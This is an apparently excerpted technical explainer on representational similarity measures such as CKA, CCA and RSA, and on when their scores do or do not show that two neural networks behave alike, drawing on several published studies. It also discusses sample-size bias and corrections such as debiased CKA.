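| RSA, Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation | 0.99999 |
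| Linear CKA | 0.99995 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.995 |
| Linear regression, predicting the reference | 0.990 |
| PWCCA, weighted by the reference | 0.91 |
| Mean CCA | 0.50 |

SVCCA gives a perfect score because it discards the reference's second direction, which holds just under 1% of the variance (1/101). Mean CCA falls below 1.00 only if the software counts the dead unit as a direction with zero correlation. If the software removes that unit's empty column first, only one direction remains and mean CCA is also 1.00.

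This does not make CCA the right choice in general, because none of the measures accounts for which direction the readout uses. If the reference's answer had depended on the first unit instead, losing the second would not have changed the answer, but mean CCA would still have been 0.50.

Harvey and colleagues' result helps explain why linear CKA gives little weight to the small direction. Kz is 400 times the target when the target is the sign of the first unit, but only 4 times the target when it is the sign of the second, because the penalty on large weights prevents the readout from amplifying a weak signal. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the first unit.

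Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive general formulas for a closely related change. They replace one direction with random noise of the same variance instead of deleting it. If λᵢ is the variance of direction i and k is the replaced direction, then

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ² and Procrustes similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ.

For variances of 100 and 1, the formulas give 0.9999 and 0.990. The scores are slightly lower than after deletion because the noise gives the candidate variance that has no counterpart in the reference. Cloos and colleagues checked the formulas on recordings from five experiments with monkeys and found that the formulas fitted well.

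The gap between Procrustes similarity and linear CKA grows when many low-variance directions are removed together. Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 100 and a hundred directions with a variance of 1 each. Deleting those hundred directions removes half of the total variance. Procrustes similarity falls to 0.71, but linear CKA is still 0.995.

A direction with low variance can still be important. Trained networks do tend to develop large variation along directions that help with their task, so the example may be unusual for a classifier's main decision. But variance also depends on how often a unit is active. A unit that is 10 on half of the inputs and −10 on the rest has a variance of 100. A unit that is 10 on 1% of the inputs and zero on the rest has a variance of only 0.99, although it is just as strong when active. Losing it could change every answer in that 1% while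 linear CKA stayed near 1. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that two models behave alike on rare inputs.

Cloos and colleagues also tested whether a high score guarantees that task information is present. They started with random numbers and gradually adjusted them to raise their similarity to a set of brain recordings. At each stage they trained a classifier to extract a task variable from the artificial data. In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots, and the variable was whether they had been told to attend to the colour or the motion. Even when CKA was close to 1, the classifier did worse on the artificial data than on the real recordings. The same happened when similarity was measured by linear regression without safeguards against overfitting.

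No single threshold worked across measures or datasets. For one set of recordings, the score at which the artificial data held most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For an angular version of Procrustes similarity, that threshold was about 0.5 on this dataset but 0.8 on another. Trained models differ from these artificial datasets, which Cloos and colleagues built to score well, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how often they occur.

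Irrelevant activity that two models share can also hide a difference. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports a simulation in which the activity that determined the decisions stayed the same while shared activity unrelated to the task grew stronger. RSA soon reflected mainly the irrelevant activity, while a measure that compares only the variables behind the decisions was generally unaffected. Davari and colleagues note that Frances Ding and colleagues found a similar weakness in linear CKA when they deleted low-variance directions from trained networks.

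### The compared layer may come too early

Two models that receive the same inputs have identical tables at the input, so every measure would give them a perfect score there, even if one model had never been trained. The scores can show a difference only after the models' layers have processed the inputs differently, and one or two layers may not be enough.

Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer image network. They trained the first on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the correct labels. They trained the second on the same photographs with random labels, which it could only memorise, and left the third untrained. The second and third networks should classify new photographs no better than chance, because neither was trained with the correct labels.

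In the early layers, CKA between the correctly trained network and each of the others was relatively high, whether the networks started from the same random weights or different ones. Yet the filters in the first two layers (the small grids of weights that the network slides across an image) looked very different. Davari and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on these layers' activations, and the results supported their view that the features were not equally useful.

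Two models can have a near-perfect CKA score at an early layer, probably because early layers stay close to the input. Photographs that differ greatly in brightness or colour probably produce very different activations under almost any filters, trained or not, so CKA would mostly reflect similarities between the photographs themselves. Nearly the whole network comes after an early layer and therefore belongs to the readout in the bound. The difference in behaviour then falls in the term that the score does not measure.

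An untrained network is a useful baseline. If it scores 0.9 against the reference at some layer, a candidate's score of 0.9 at that layer is not evidence of a match. Comparing later layers reduces this problem, but two models can still score high there and differ in the remaining readout or in a direction with little variance.

### When representational similarity is sufficient

Almudévar and Ortega's theorem seems to contradict these examples. It uses conditional mutual information, written I(A; B | D), which is how much A reduces the uncertainty about B for someone who already knows D. Let X be the input and Y the right answer to some task. The two representations are functionally similar for that task if

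I(C; Y | R) = 0 and I(R; Y | C) = 0,

and they are representationally similar if

I(C; X | R) = 0 and I(R; X | C) = 0.

The second pair of conditions implies the first because Y is a function of X, so a representation that adds no information about X adds none about Y.

These definitions require exact equality, so they do not cover a pair that scores 0.99. They also do not depend on how a representation encodes its information. Suppose that an untrained network and a trained one each give different inputs different activations. Each representation then identifies the input exactly, so the other can add no information. The definitions therefore count the two networks as similar, however hard it is to extract the answer from the untrained network's activations.

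For this reason, Almudévar and Ortega also prove a version that limits what a readout can do by choosing a family of allowed maps, such as rotations or all linear maps with a constant added. Two representations R and C are similar under that family if one allowed map turns R into C without loss and another turns C back into R. The family must also be closed under composition, meaning that applying one allowed map after another gives an allowed map.

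In the proof of this version, ψ turns the candidate's activations C into the reference's activations R, so R = ψ(C), and h is the reference's readout. Then h(ψ(C)) = h(R) on every input, so applying ψ and then h to the candidate's activations reproduces the reference's outputs. The theorem does not imply that the candidate's own readout produces those outputs.

If R = CQ exactly, the first term of the output-difference bound is zero. The second term would also be zero if the candidate's readout were QW, and the theorem guarantees that such a readout exists. But the candidate's actual readout is V, which may differ from QW. The theorem therefore supports the claim that changing only the candidate's readout could make it match the reference, but not the stronger claim that it already matches.

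The example with the dead unit is also consistent with the theorem. The representations have a CKA of 0.99995, but they are not similar in the sense the theorem requires, because no map can recover (10, 1) and (10, −1) from two copies of (10, 0).

### How the theorem fares with imperfect scores

Almudévar and Ortega tested the relationship between representational and functional similarity on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, trained on six datasets. They made 12,459 comparisons between layers. Their representational score was the share of one layer's variance that the best allowed map from the other layer could explain. For the functional score, they stitched two models together by passing the output of one model's early layers through a small trained connector into the other's later layers. They then divided the combined model's accuracy by that of the model that supplied the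 later layers, and counted a ratio above 0.95 as high functional similarity.

As the representational score approached 1, the probability of a ratio above 0.95 also approached 1. This held for rotations, rotations with uniform scaling, and linear maps with a constant added. Almudévar and Ortega think this confirms that representational similarity is sufficient.

The result is encouraging, but it is a frequency among these networks and doesn't guarantee the same for a new pair. In the example with the dead unit, the representational score is 0.99 in the worse direction, but no connector from the candidate to the reference's readout can give a ratio above 0.50. Increasing the first unit's variance would bring the score arbitrarily close to 1 without improving the ratio.

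Some of the agreement at the top of the scale also seems to be automatic. The reported numbers of models, layers and comparisons add up only if each layer was also compared with itself. These 353 self-comparisons would be expected to give a perfect score and an accuracy ratio of about 1. Nearly a quarter of all the comparisons were between layers of the same network.

The functional score measures accuracy, and two models with equal accuracy can disagree on many inputs. It also uses a specially trained connector, so it does not show how the candidate behaves with its own readout. Almudévar and Ortega tested only image classifiers and did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

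Almudévar and Ortega compared three standard measures with their own score for rotations with scaling, using only the networks without convolutions. Their score was strongly related to CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (0.91) but less strongly to SVCCA (0.65). They describe all three measures as empirical proxies and not strict estimates of the quantity in the theorem, so a high CKA does not by itself establish that the theorem's condition holds.

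Many pairs of models in the experiment also behaved similarly despite low representational similarity scores, as the theorem allows. Braun and colleagues have studied how behavior and representation can vary separately in linear networks.

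## Why can two models that behave alike get a low score?

A change in a hidden layer makes no difference to the output if later layers undo it, as in the stretched example. The simplest case is a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear function between them. For an input x, written as a column of numbers, the hidden activations are W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same for every possible input, because

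W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁),

but the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x.

This change does not affect CCA, but it generally lowers linear CKA and Procrustes similarity. Suppose the layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance and Q multiplies one of them by 100. Linear CKA between the old and new layers is then 0.10 and Procrustes similarity is 0.20, although the two networks compute the same function.

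Switching to CCA doesn't solve the problem, because a layer can also contain activity that the readout discards. Suppose two models each have two hidden units. In both models, the first unit has a variance of 1 and determines the output, while the second has a variance of 100 and an outgoing weight of zero. The second unit tracks brightness in one model and background colour in the other, and these are uncorrelated with each other and with the first unit. The models' outputs are identical, but mean CCA is 0.5, Procrustes similarity is about 0.01 and linear CKA is 0.0001. The same imbalance between a strong and a weak direction caused the opposite error in the earlier example with the dead unit.

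### Which solutions fix the geometry

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every way a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible training error, and distinguishes four classes of solution. In the table, X holds the training inputs as columns, and the similarity matrix is the Gram matrix used in linear CKA, before centring.

| Class of solution | What it minimises, besides training error | Similarity matrix |
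|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Nearly free |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Nearly free |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

A general linear solution can respond in any way to input directions that never occur in the training data, while a least-squares solution gives no output for them. On the training data the two classes have the same freedom. Their hidden activations are

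H = Q√S VᵀX + ΓPX.

The first term carries the information the task needs. V holds the relevant input directions, S holds how strongly each affects the output, and Q can be any matrix that keeps these directions distinct. The second term carries input that is irrelevant to the task, which P selects. Γ is almost arbitrary, as long as the readout can still cancel any interference with the first term.

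Braun and colleagues showed how much a network's hidden activations can vary while it still solves its task. Their network learns the position of several items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve this task perfectly while the items' hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant. The similarity matrix of these activations contains no sign of the hierarchy.

Within each of the two minimum-norm classes, hidden activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the training data alone determine the similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific and those of the other classes task-agnostic. But the two minimum-norm classes have different similarity matrices unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm solution has a matrix that reflects the hierarchy, while the minimum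 weight-norm solution has one that mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs, both have task-specific representations, and still get an imperfect RSA score.

Braun and colleagues also changed the weights at random, step by step, while staying within a given class of solution, and compared the resulting hidden layers. RSA scores involving a task-agnostic representation fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Linear regression R² was on average only slightly higher for networks with the same function than for networks with different functions. It depended more on the class of solution, and was lowest when a task-agnostic representation was predicted from a task-specific one, because the task-specific one lacks the irrelevant activity. Predicting the reference from the candidate, which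 otherwise makes sense in an audit, can therefore give a low score to a candidate that only lacks activity the reference never used.

### Noise in the weights and noise in the inputs

Separately trained networks often do develop similar representations, so something must usually restrict this freedom. Braun and colleagues suggest that it is robustness to errors in the weights. To see why, suppose a network has a single hidden unit and outputs w₂w₁x, where w₂w₁ = 1 and x² averages 1.

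Random noise of variance σ² in the input adds (w₂w₁)²σ² = σ² to the expected squared error. This depends only on the product of the weights, so it makes no difference how the network divides the product between them. Noise of the same variance in each weight adds

σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴.

The first term is 2σ² if both weights are 1, but about 100σ² if they are 10 and 0.1, so noise in the weights favours the balanced solution.

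The same distinction holds for larger networks. The expected loss from input noise grows with ‖W₂W₁‖², which Q does not change. The expected loss from suitably scaled weight noise grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², which the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. Because of the ‖W₁X‖² term, unused activity also increases this loss. If a strongly active unit has an outgoing weight of zero, its activity doesn't affect the output until noise changes that weight. Braun and colleagues prove that performing well on new data doesn't require task-specific geometry either, since task-agnostic solutions can also achieve the lowest error on a second dataset.

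These proofs cover only linear networks, but experiments with a two-layer ReLU network gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained it to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small random weights, which led to task-specific representations. They then adjusted it until its activations on 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while its answer for every training image stayed the same.

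Other tests used three changes that preserve a ReLU network's output exactly: multiplying a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by the same positive number, adding units with outgoing weights of zero, and duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights. All three kinds of altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights, although the duplicated units partly averaged the noise out. None of the changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in the inputs.

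The theory describes the solutions that exist but doesn't predict which of them training will find. Braun and colleagues note that their results are compatible with the view that gradient descent tends towards small-norm solutions, and that some forms of regularisation explicitly favour such solutions. A low score is therefore probably stronger evidence of different behaviour when the two models had the same training procedure than when the candidate's origin is unknown.

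### When the output probabilities are exactly equal

For the last hidden layer there is a result that limits how different two matching models can be. It covers models that output probabilities of the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the last hidden layer's activations for input x and g(y) is the vector of readout weights for answer y. Current language models have this form, as do many classifiers. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another, y₀, and taking logarithms gives

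log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, the right-hand sides must be equal for every input and answer. Choose as many answers as the layer has units, and put the differences g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L, and likewise L′ for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if L is invertible,

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x).

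One model's activations are thus a fixed linear transformation of the other's. This is called linear identifiability, and Roeder and colleagues, among others, have proved versions of it. It requires a diversity condition, under which the activations and the differences between readout vectors each span the whole layer. Mean CCA is then exactly 1, but linear CKA can still be low because the transformation need not be a rotation.

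The diversity condition can hold only if there are more possible answers than units. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer units in its last layer. A ten-class image classifier with 512 units cannot meet it. Its ten readout vectors have at most nine independent differences, so at least 503 directions in the layer have no effect on the probabilities. Two classifiers with identical outputs can differ in all of these directions.

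A mean CCA below 1 at the last hidden layer therefore shows that two language models have different output probabilities if they are of equal width and satisfy the condition, but it does not show this for the ten-class classifier. Neither conclusion extends to earlier layers, where Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem.

### When the probabilities are only close

Separately trained models almost never assign exactly equal probabilities, so a practical test needs a version of the result that holds when the probabilities are only close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that no such version exists when closeness is measured by KL divergence. The divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their last hidden layers are far from linearly related.

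The construction is easiest to picture in a layer with two units and at least four possible answers. Each answer has a readout vector of length ρ that points in a different direction from the origin. The inputs form clusters, each closest in direction to its own answer's vector. In the second model, the answers' vectors are shuffled around the origin, and each cluster moves with its answer. Every input keeps its length and its angle to its own answer's vector, so the score for that answer doesn't change, but different answers now lie nearby.

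An invertible linear map can only preserve or reverse the order of the answers around the origin, so it cannot turn one arrangement into the other if the shuffle changes that order in any other way. The activations do not depend on ρ, so they stay equally dissimilar as ρ grows. But a larger ρ makes both models more certain of the same answer, so the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

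KL divergence fails here because it gives almost no weight to very unlikely answers, even though they affect the geometry as much as likely ones do. Suppose one model gives an answer a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. With only two possible answers, the KL divergence is about 0.000006, but the log ratio in the identifiability equation differs by 6.9. An image model that puts nearly all its probability on "cat" and "dog" still has to assign some to "spaceship" and "chair", and two models can do so very differently. The same applies to a language model when only a few next tokens are plausible.

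Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks. They repeatedly trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a two-unit last hidden layer. In one trained network, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, while in another it lay between automobiles and horses, a rearrangement much like the one in the proof. The two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean CCA was only 0.55. This shows that equally good models can have dissimilar representations. It doesn't show that models with nearly equal outputs can, because the KL divergence between the two networks was large, at about 1.1. The last hidden layer was also far narrower than usual.

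### Output distances that do guarantee similarity

If two models are close under a measure that gives substantial weight to unlikely answers, their representations must be similar. Nielsen and colleagues construct one such measure. They divide each answer's log-probabilities by how much they typically vary, then measure how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across inputs and across answers. If the resulting distance is at most ε and the layer has M units, the dissimilarity between suitably transformed representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity.

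The guarantee is weak for wide layers because it is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of units. That limit is 0.25 for two units but 0.0005 for a thousand. For the CIFAR-10 pair, ε was about 1.55, which is too large for the guarantee to be informative. However, in experiments on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks were closer to each other under this distance and had more similar representations.

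A simpler measure appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Logits are a model's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. After shifting each input's logits so that they average zero, the squared logit distance d² is the sum of squared differences between the two models' logits, averaged over the inputs. The paper proves that

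mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of the M directions that the layer can produce. With two units, μ = 1 and d² = 0.1, mean CCA must be at least 0.95. With μ = 0.01, the right-hand side is −4 and the bound guarantees nothing. A layer with a very weak direction therefore needs a much closer match in logits.

KL can also provide a guarantee if neither model ever gives any answer a probability below some positive number τ. Then

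d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL.

But τ cannot exceed one divided by the number of possible answers. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the multiplier is therefore at least 23 million, so a KL divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that d² is below about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that no proof could improve the bound's dependence on τ by more than a logarithmic factor.

In one set of distillation experiments, student models learned to imitate a teacher's outputs. Some students minimised KL divergence from the teacher, and others minimised a distance between their logits and the teacher's. On an artificial task with seven classes, all the students matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but mean CCA with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 48% for the KL students and 49% for the logit students, while mean CCA was 0.52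 and about 0.77. Models with similar accuracy can therefore have different representations. The results are weaker evidence that low KL fails to ensure similar representations, because on the artificial task the logit students ended up with the lower KL.

A low score for a KL student is a false rejection if the user needs only the right class labels. But on a dataset of artificial bird images, the teacher's activations also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Linear classifiers could recover these attributes from the logit students' activations, though less accurately than from the teacher's. From the KL students' activations, they did hardly better than chance. A user who monitors a model through such classifiers would be right to reject the KL student.

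### Moving a group of inputs

The examples with Q change how strongly the units respond. Davari and colleagues show that linear CKA can also fall when a group of inputs moves while everything else stays in place. They start with two identical copies of a representation, centred so that its average is zero. In one copy they leave a share ρ of the inputs where they are, with ρ at most one half, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows without limit, linear CKA between the two copies approaches

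[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / average of ‖x‖²] × √D.

The first factor depends only on how many inputs stay in place, and it is small when few do. In the second factor, m is the average activation vector of the unmoved inputs and x is the activation vector of any input. This factor is small if m is close to the average activation vector of all the inputs before the move.

D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the representation effectively uses. It is defined as D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. D equals 1 when all the variance lies in one direction, and p when it is spread equally over p directions.

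Suppose that a tenth of the inputs stay in place, the norm ratio is 0.3 and the participation ratio is 9. The limit is

(0.1 / 0.9) × 0.3 × √9 = 0.1.

The formula does not depend on the direction of the shift. After a very large shift, almost all the variance in the altered copy comes from the gap between the two groups, so its Gram matrix contains little information beyond which group each input belongs to. CKA then measures how well this split describes the original representation.

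Such a shift does not change the outputs if the next layer's weights map its direction to zero. The ten-class classifier with 512 units has at least 503 independent directions that do not affect its probabilities, so a large group of inputs could move along any of them without changing any answer or confidence level.

The theorem also applies to a single outlier because, after centring, moving one input is equivalent to moving all the others in the opposite direction. With 10,000 inputs, the first factor is 1/9,999, so the limit is usually close to zero. But the outlier has to be extreme. To add as much variance as all the other inputs together, it must lie about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) as far from the centre as a typical input. Davari and colleagues likewise found that a single point had to move relatively far.

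Moving a whole class lowered CKA much sooner. Davari and colleagues shifted one class in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network without moving it across the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original quickly fell to zero, although the same linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both versions. Matching accuracy is a weaker kind of match than identical outputs, since moving a class further from a boundary can change the model's confidence without changing its answers.

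In a test on two artificial clusters, CKA with an RBF kernel also fell below 0.2 when one cluster moved away from the other. It stayed high only with a very narrow kernel, which Davari and colleagues consider less informative because it mainly captures very local, perhaps trivial, relationships.

### Networks trained to produce a chosen CKA

Davari and colleagues also tested whether they could deliberately change CKA scores through training. They calculated CKA between every pair of layers in a CIFAR-10 network, then continued training it to move those scores towards a chosen pattern while keeping its outputs close to the original ones.

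| Goal for linear CKA | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9% |
| Raise it between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| Raise it between all layers | 85.5% |
| Lower it between all layers | 85.4% |

Networks could also be trained so that their table of CKA scores resembled a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. Lowering the scores computed with an RBF kernel reduced accuracy slightly more, to 84.3%. In the network trained to raise CKA between all layers, part of a single class had moved away from the rest, as in the theorem, although the training did not target this change.

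These scores compare layers within one network, so they do not directly show how much someone can change the CKA between a candidate and a reference. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how many individual answers changed, although the training encouraged similar outputs. Still, someone who controls a model's training has considerable control over its CKA scores.

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. They advise particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown, inconsistent or uncontrolled, as with models downloaded from the internet. Many candidate models were produced by such procedures.

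### Do repaired measures help?

Several newer measures are designed to ignore harmless changes in geometry. Some are based on the idea that training determines certain relations among inputs, while the rest vary by chance. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, argues that absolute positions and the orientation of the axes are arbitrary, while the angles between related concepts and the grouping of inputs tend to persist across models. That may often be true of trained networks, but the elephant examples show that models can produce identical outputs without sharing these relations.

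In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) change the kernel in CKA so that only close neighbours count. For each input, they find the k nearest other inputs, give each a weight that decreases with distance, and set all other weights to zero. They scale each input's weights to the same total, which limits the influence of outliers. The remaining steps resemble ordinary CKA. When they moved two artificial clusters apart, ordinary CKA fell, but the new score levelled off at a high value because the points within each cluster kept their neighbours.

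Latent functional maps, from Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Functional Maps*, also begin by linking each input to its nearest neighbours, which gives one graph per model. For each graph they calculate a set of patterns that vary smoothly from neighbour to neighbour (eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian). They then fit a matrix T that translates patterns on one graph into patterns on the other. If the two representations have the same local geometry, TᵀT has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The score is therefore

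1 − ‖off-diagonal part of TᵀT‖² / ‖TᵀT‖².

Fumero and colleagues repeated the test in which one class of CIFAR-10 images moves away from the others. CKA fell as the class moved further, while their score remained high. The map also showed where the representations differed, since most of the distortion was on images from the moved class. That could help an auditor decide which inputs to examine. But the results can be sensitive to the number of eigenvectors, and Fumero and colleagues say that finding the best number without extensive experiments is an open problem.

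Both measures deal with one cause of false rejection, but they can increase false acceptance. Suppose a candidate has the same readout as the reference, but its activations for cats have all shifted together into an empty region on the "dog" side of the boundary. The candidate now labels every cat a dog, but the cats still have the same neighbours, so a neighbour-based score stays high. The published tests moved clusters in ways meant to be harmless, so they do not show that either measure can distinguish a harmless shift from a harmful one.

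The new measures also don't address every cause of false rejection. In the example with the two unused units, the strong activity in those units largely determines which inputs are neighbours, so a neighbour-based score would probably be low despite the identical outputs. On the ReSi benchmark, Islam and colleagues found that their measure ranked best on average for image models, but ordinary CKA clearly ranked best for language models.

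Nielsen and colleagues (2026) propose a different fix, a measure that includes the readout. It uses both models' readout weights to calculate the linear map that would relate their activations if their outputs were equal, which is (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ in the identifiability equation. It then calculates how far the activations depart from that map, averaged over all the ways of choosing answers for L. Under conditions slightly stronger than diversity, the result is zero exactly when the two models' logits are the same. This avoids falsely rejecting an exact match, and it would also detect the shifted cats. But the measure applies only to last hidden layers of equal width, and the number of ways to choose the answers is enormous for a large vocabulary. Anyone who has the activations and readout weights it requires can also calculate the logits and compare those directly.

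## How much does the score depend on the inputs and the sample size?

The same two models can get very different scores depending on the choice and number of inputs. Too few inputs usually push scores up. For example, with 1,000 inputs and layers of 4,096 units, ordinary linear CKA between two tables of unrelated random numbers is about 0.80.

### When units outnumber inputs

The problem is worst for CCA and other measures that ignore every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues point out that these measures give the same score to all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. In the simplest case, the two numbers are equal, so the reference's table R and the candidate's table C are both square and invertible. The matrix A = R⁻¹C is then also invertible, and C = RA. This makes C an invertible linear map of R whatever the two models compute,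 so the candidate gets the same score as an exact copy of the reference.

A large sample does not always prevent this. Flattening a convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid gives 65,536 columns, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

Chance agreement falls only gradually as the number of units decreases. After centring, q columns of random numbers explain on average q/(N − 1) of the variance of any unrelated column, where N is the number of inputs. On 1,000 inputs, predicting the reference from a candidate with 500 random units by linear regression would therefore give an R² of about 0.50, as would the version of CCA that averages the squared correlations.

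### Linear CKA between random tables

Linear CKA is also too high when there are few inputs. Suppose R and C each have N rows and p columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The shortcut formula for linear CKA divides ‖CᵀR‖² by ‖RᵀR‖ × ‖CᵀC‖.

Each of the p² entries of CᵀR is the sum of N products of unrelated numbers, so it averages zero, but its square averages N. The numerator is therefore about Np².

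RᵀR also has p² entries. Those off the diagonal have squares that average N, as before. Each of the p entries on the diagonal is a sum of N squares, so it is about N and its square is about N². Adding everything up gives

‖RᵀR‖² ≈ pN² + p²N = Np(N + p).

The same is true of CᵀC, so the denominator is also about Np(N + p), and

linear CKA ≈ Np² / [Np(N + p)] = p / (N + p).

For 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, the result is 4,096/(1,000 + 4,096), or about 0.80. If the layers have different widths p and q, the result for N inputs is the geometric mean of p/(N + p) and q/(N + q).

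| Inputs | Chance score, 512 units | Chance score, 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

CKA is high for random activation vectors with thousands of dimensions because both models' Gram matrices have large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one input's activation vector, which is positive in both models. The other entries are small by comparison because random vectors with that many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other.

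The formula assumes that activity is spread equally over all p units. If it isn't, the same calculation gives D/(N + D), where D is the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of directions. A layer with 4,096 units but a participation ratio of 50 has a chance score of only 0.05 on 1,000 inputs, so the number of units alone isn't enough to judge how serious the problem is in a given layer.

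Scores are also too high when the models do have something in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that, for a fixed number of inputs and a fixed degree of true similarity, linear CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider. In the paper's example, where activity is spread equally, a calculation like the one above shows that a true CKA of s appears as roughly

(Ns + p) / (N + p).

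With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, true CKA values of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.90 produce scores of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.98, respectively. A user who accepted any candidate scoring at least 0.90 would therefore accept one whose true CKA was only 0.50.

### What the debiased estimator corrects

The usual remedy is to leave out the comparisons of each input with itself. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The unbiased version of HSIC is

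HSICᵤ(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (N − 2)] / [N(N − 3)],

where 1 is a column of ones. The first term adds up the products for all pairs of different inputs, and the other two centre the data without bringing the self-comparisons back in. Debiased CKA uses HSICᵤ in place of HSIC in both the numerator and the denominator. An exact copy still scores 1, while unrelated representations score close to zero and sometimes slightly below it.

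Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared ordinary and debiased CKA in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They kept one random table at 1,024 by 1,024 and varied the width of another from 10 to 250,000 columns. By the formula above, ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. Debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity at any width.

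They then compared two image networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 of the same images. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that the responses no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled order and small but positive for the correct order in areas that handle early stages of vision. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA was the same for both orders, and debiased CKA was zero for both. Researchers who used only ordinary CKA could therefore have reported a resemblance that had nothing to do with the images.

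Debiasing corrects for a limited number of inputs but not for a limited number of units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is too low when it uses only some of a layer's units. If both layers have participation ratio D, all units have equal variance and the researcher records a different random set of Q units from each layer, the score is approximately

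true CKA / [1 + (D − 1)/Q].

With a participation ratio of 300 and 200 recorded units, two perfectly aligned layers would score about 0.40. Chun and colleagues' estimator also leaves out the products of each unit with itself. They tested it by splitting the electrodes in one brain region of a monkey into two groups, which should have a true CKA of 1. The ordinary and debiased scores were far too low, while theirs came close to 1 even with few electrodes.

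Neuroscientists can rarely avoid this problem because they cannot record every neuron. Someone with full access to two models can avoid it, but might still store only a sample of units to save space, which could cause a false rejection. If the candidate is an altered copy whose units still correspond to the reference's, storing the same units from both is safer because an unchanged copy would still score 1.

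### Comparing the score with shuffled inputs

A more general approach is to measure the chance score directly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes shuffling the rows of one table, so that each input in one model is paired with a random input in the other, and calculating the score again. After, say, 200 shuffles, one finds the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

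(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. If s is 0.85 and τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25. This works for any measure with a known maximum, and it also accounts for how the researcher has prepared the data.

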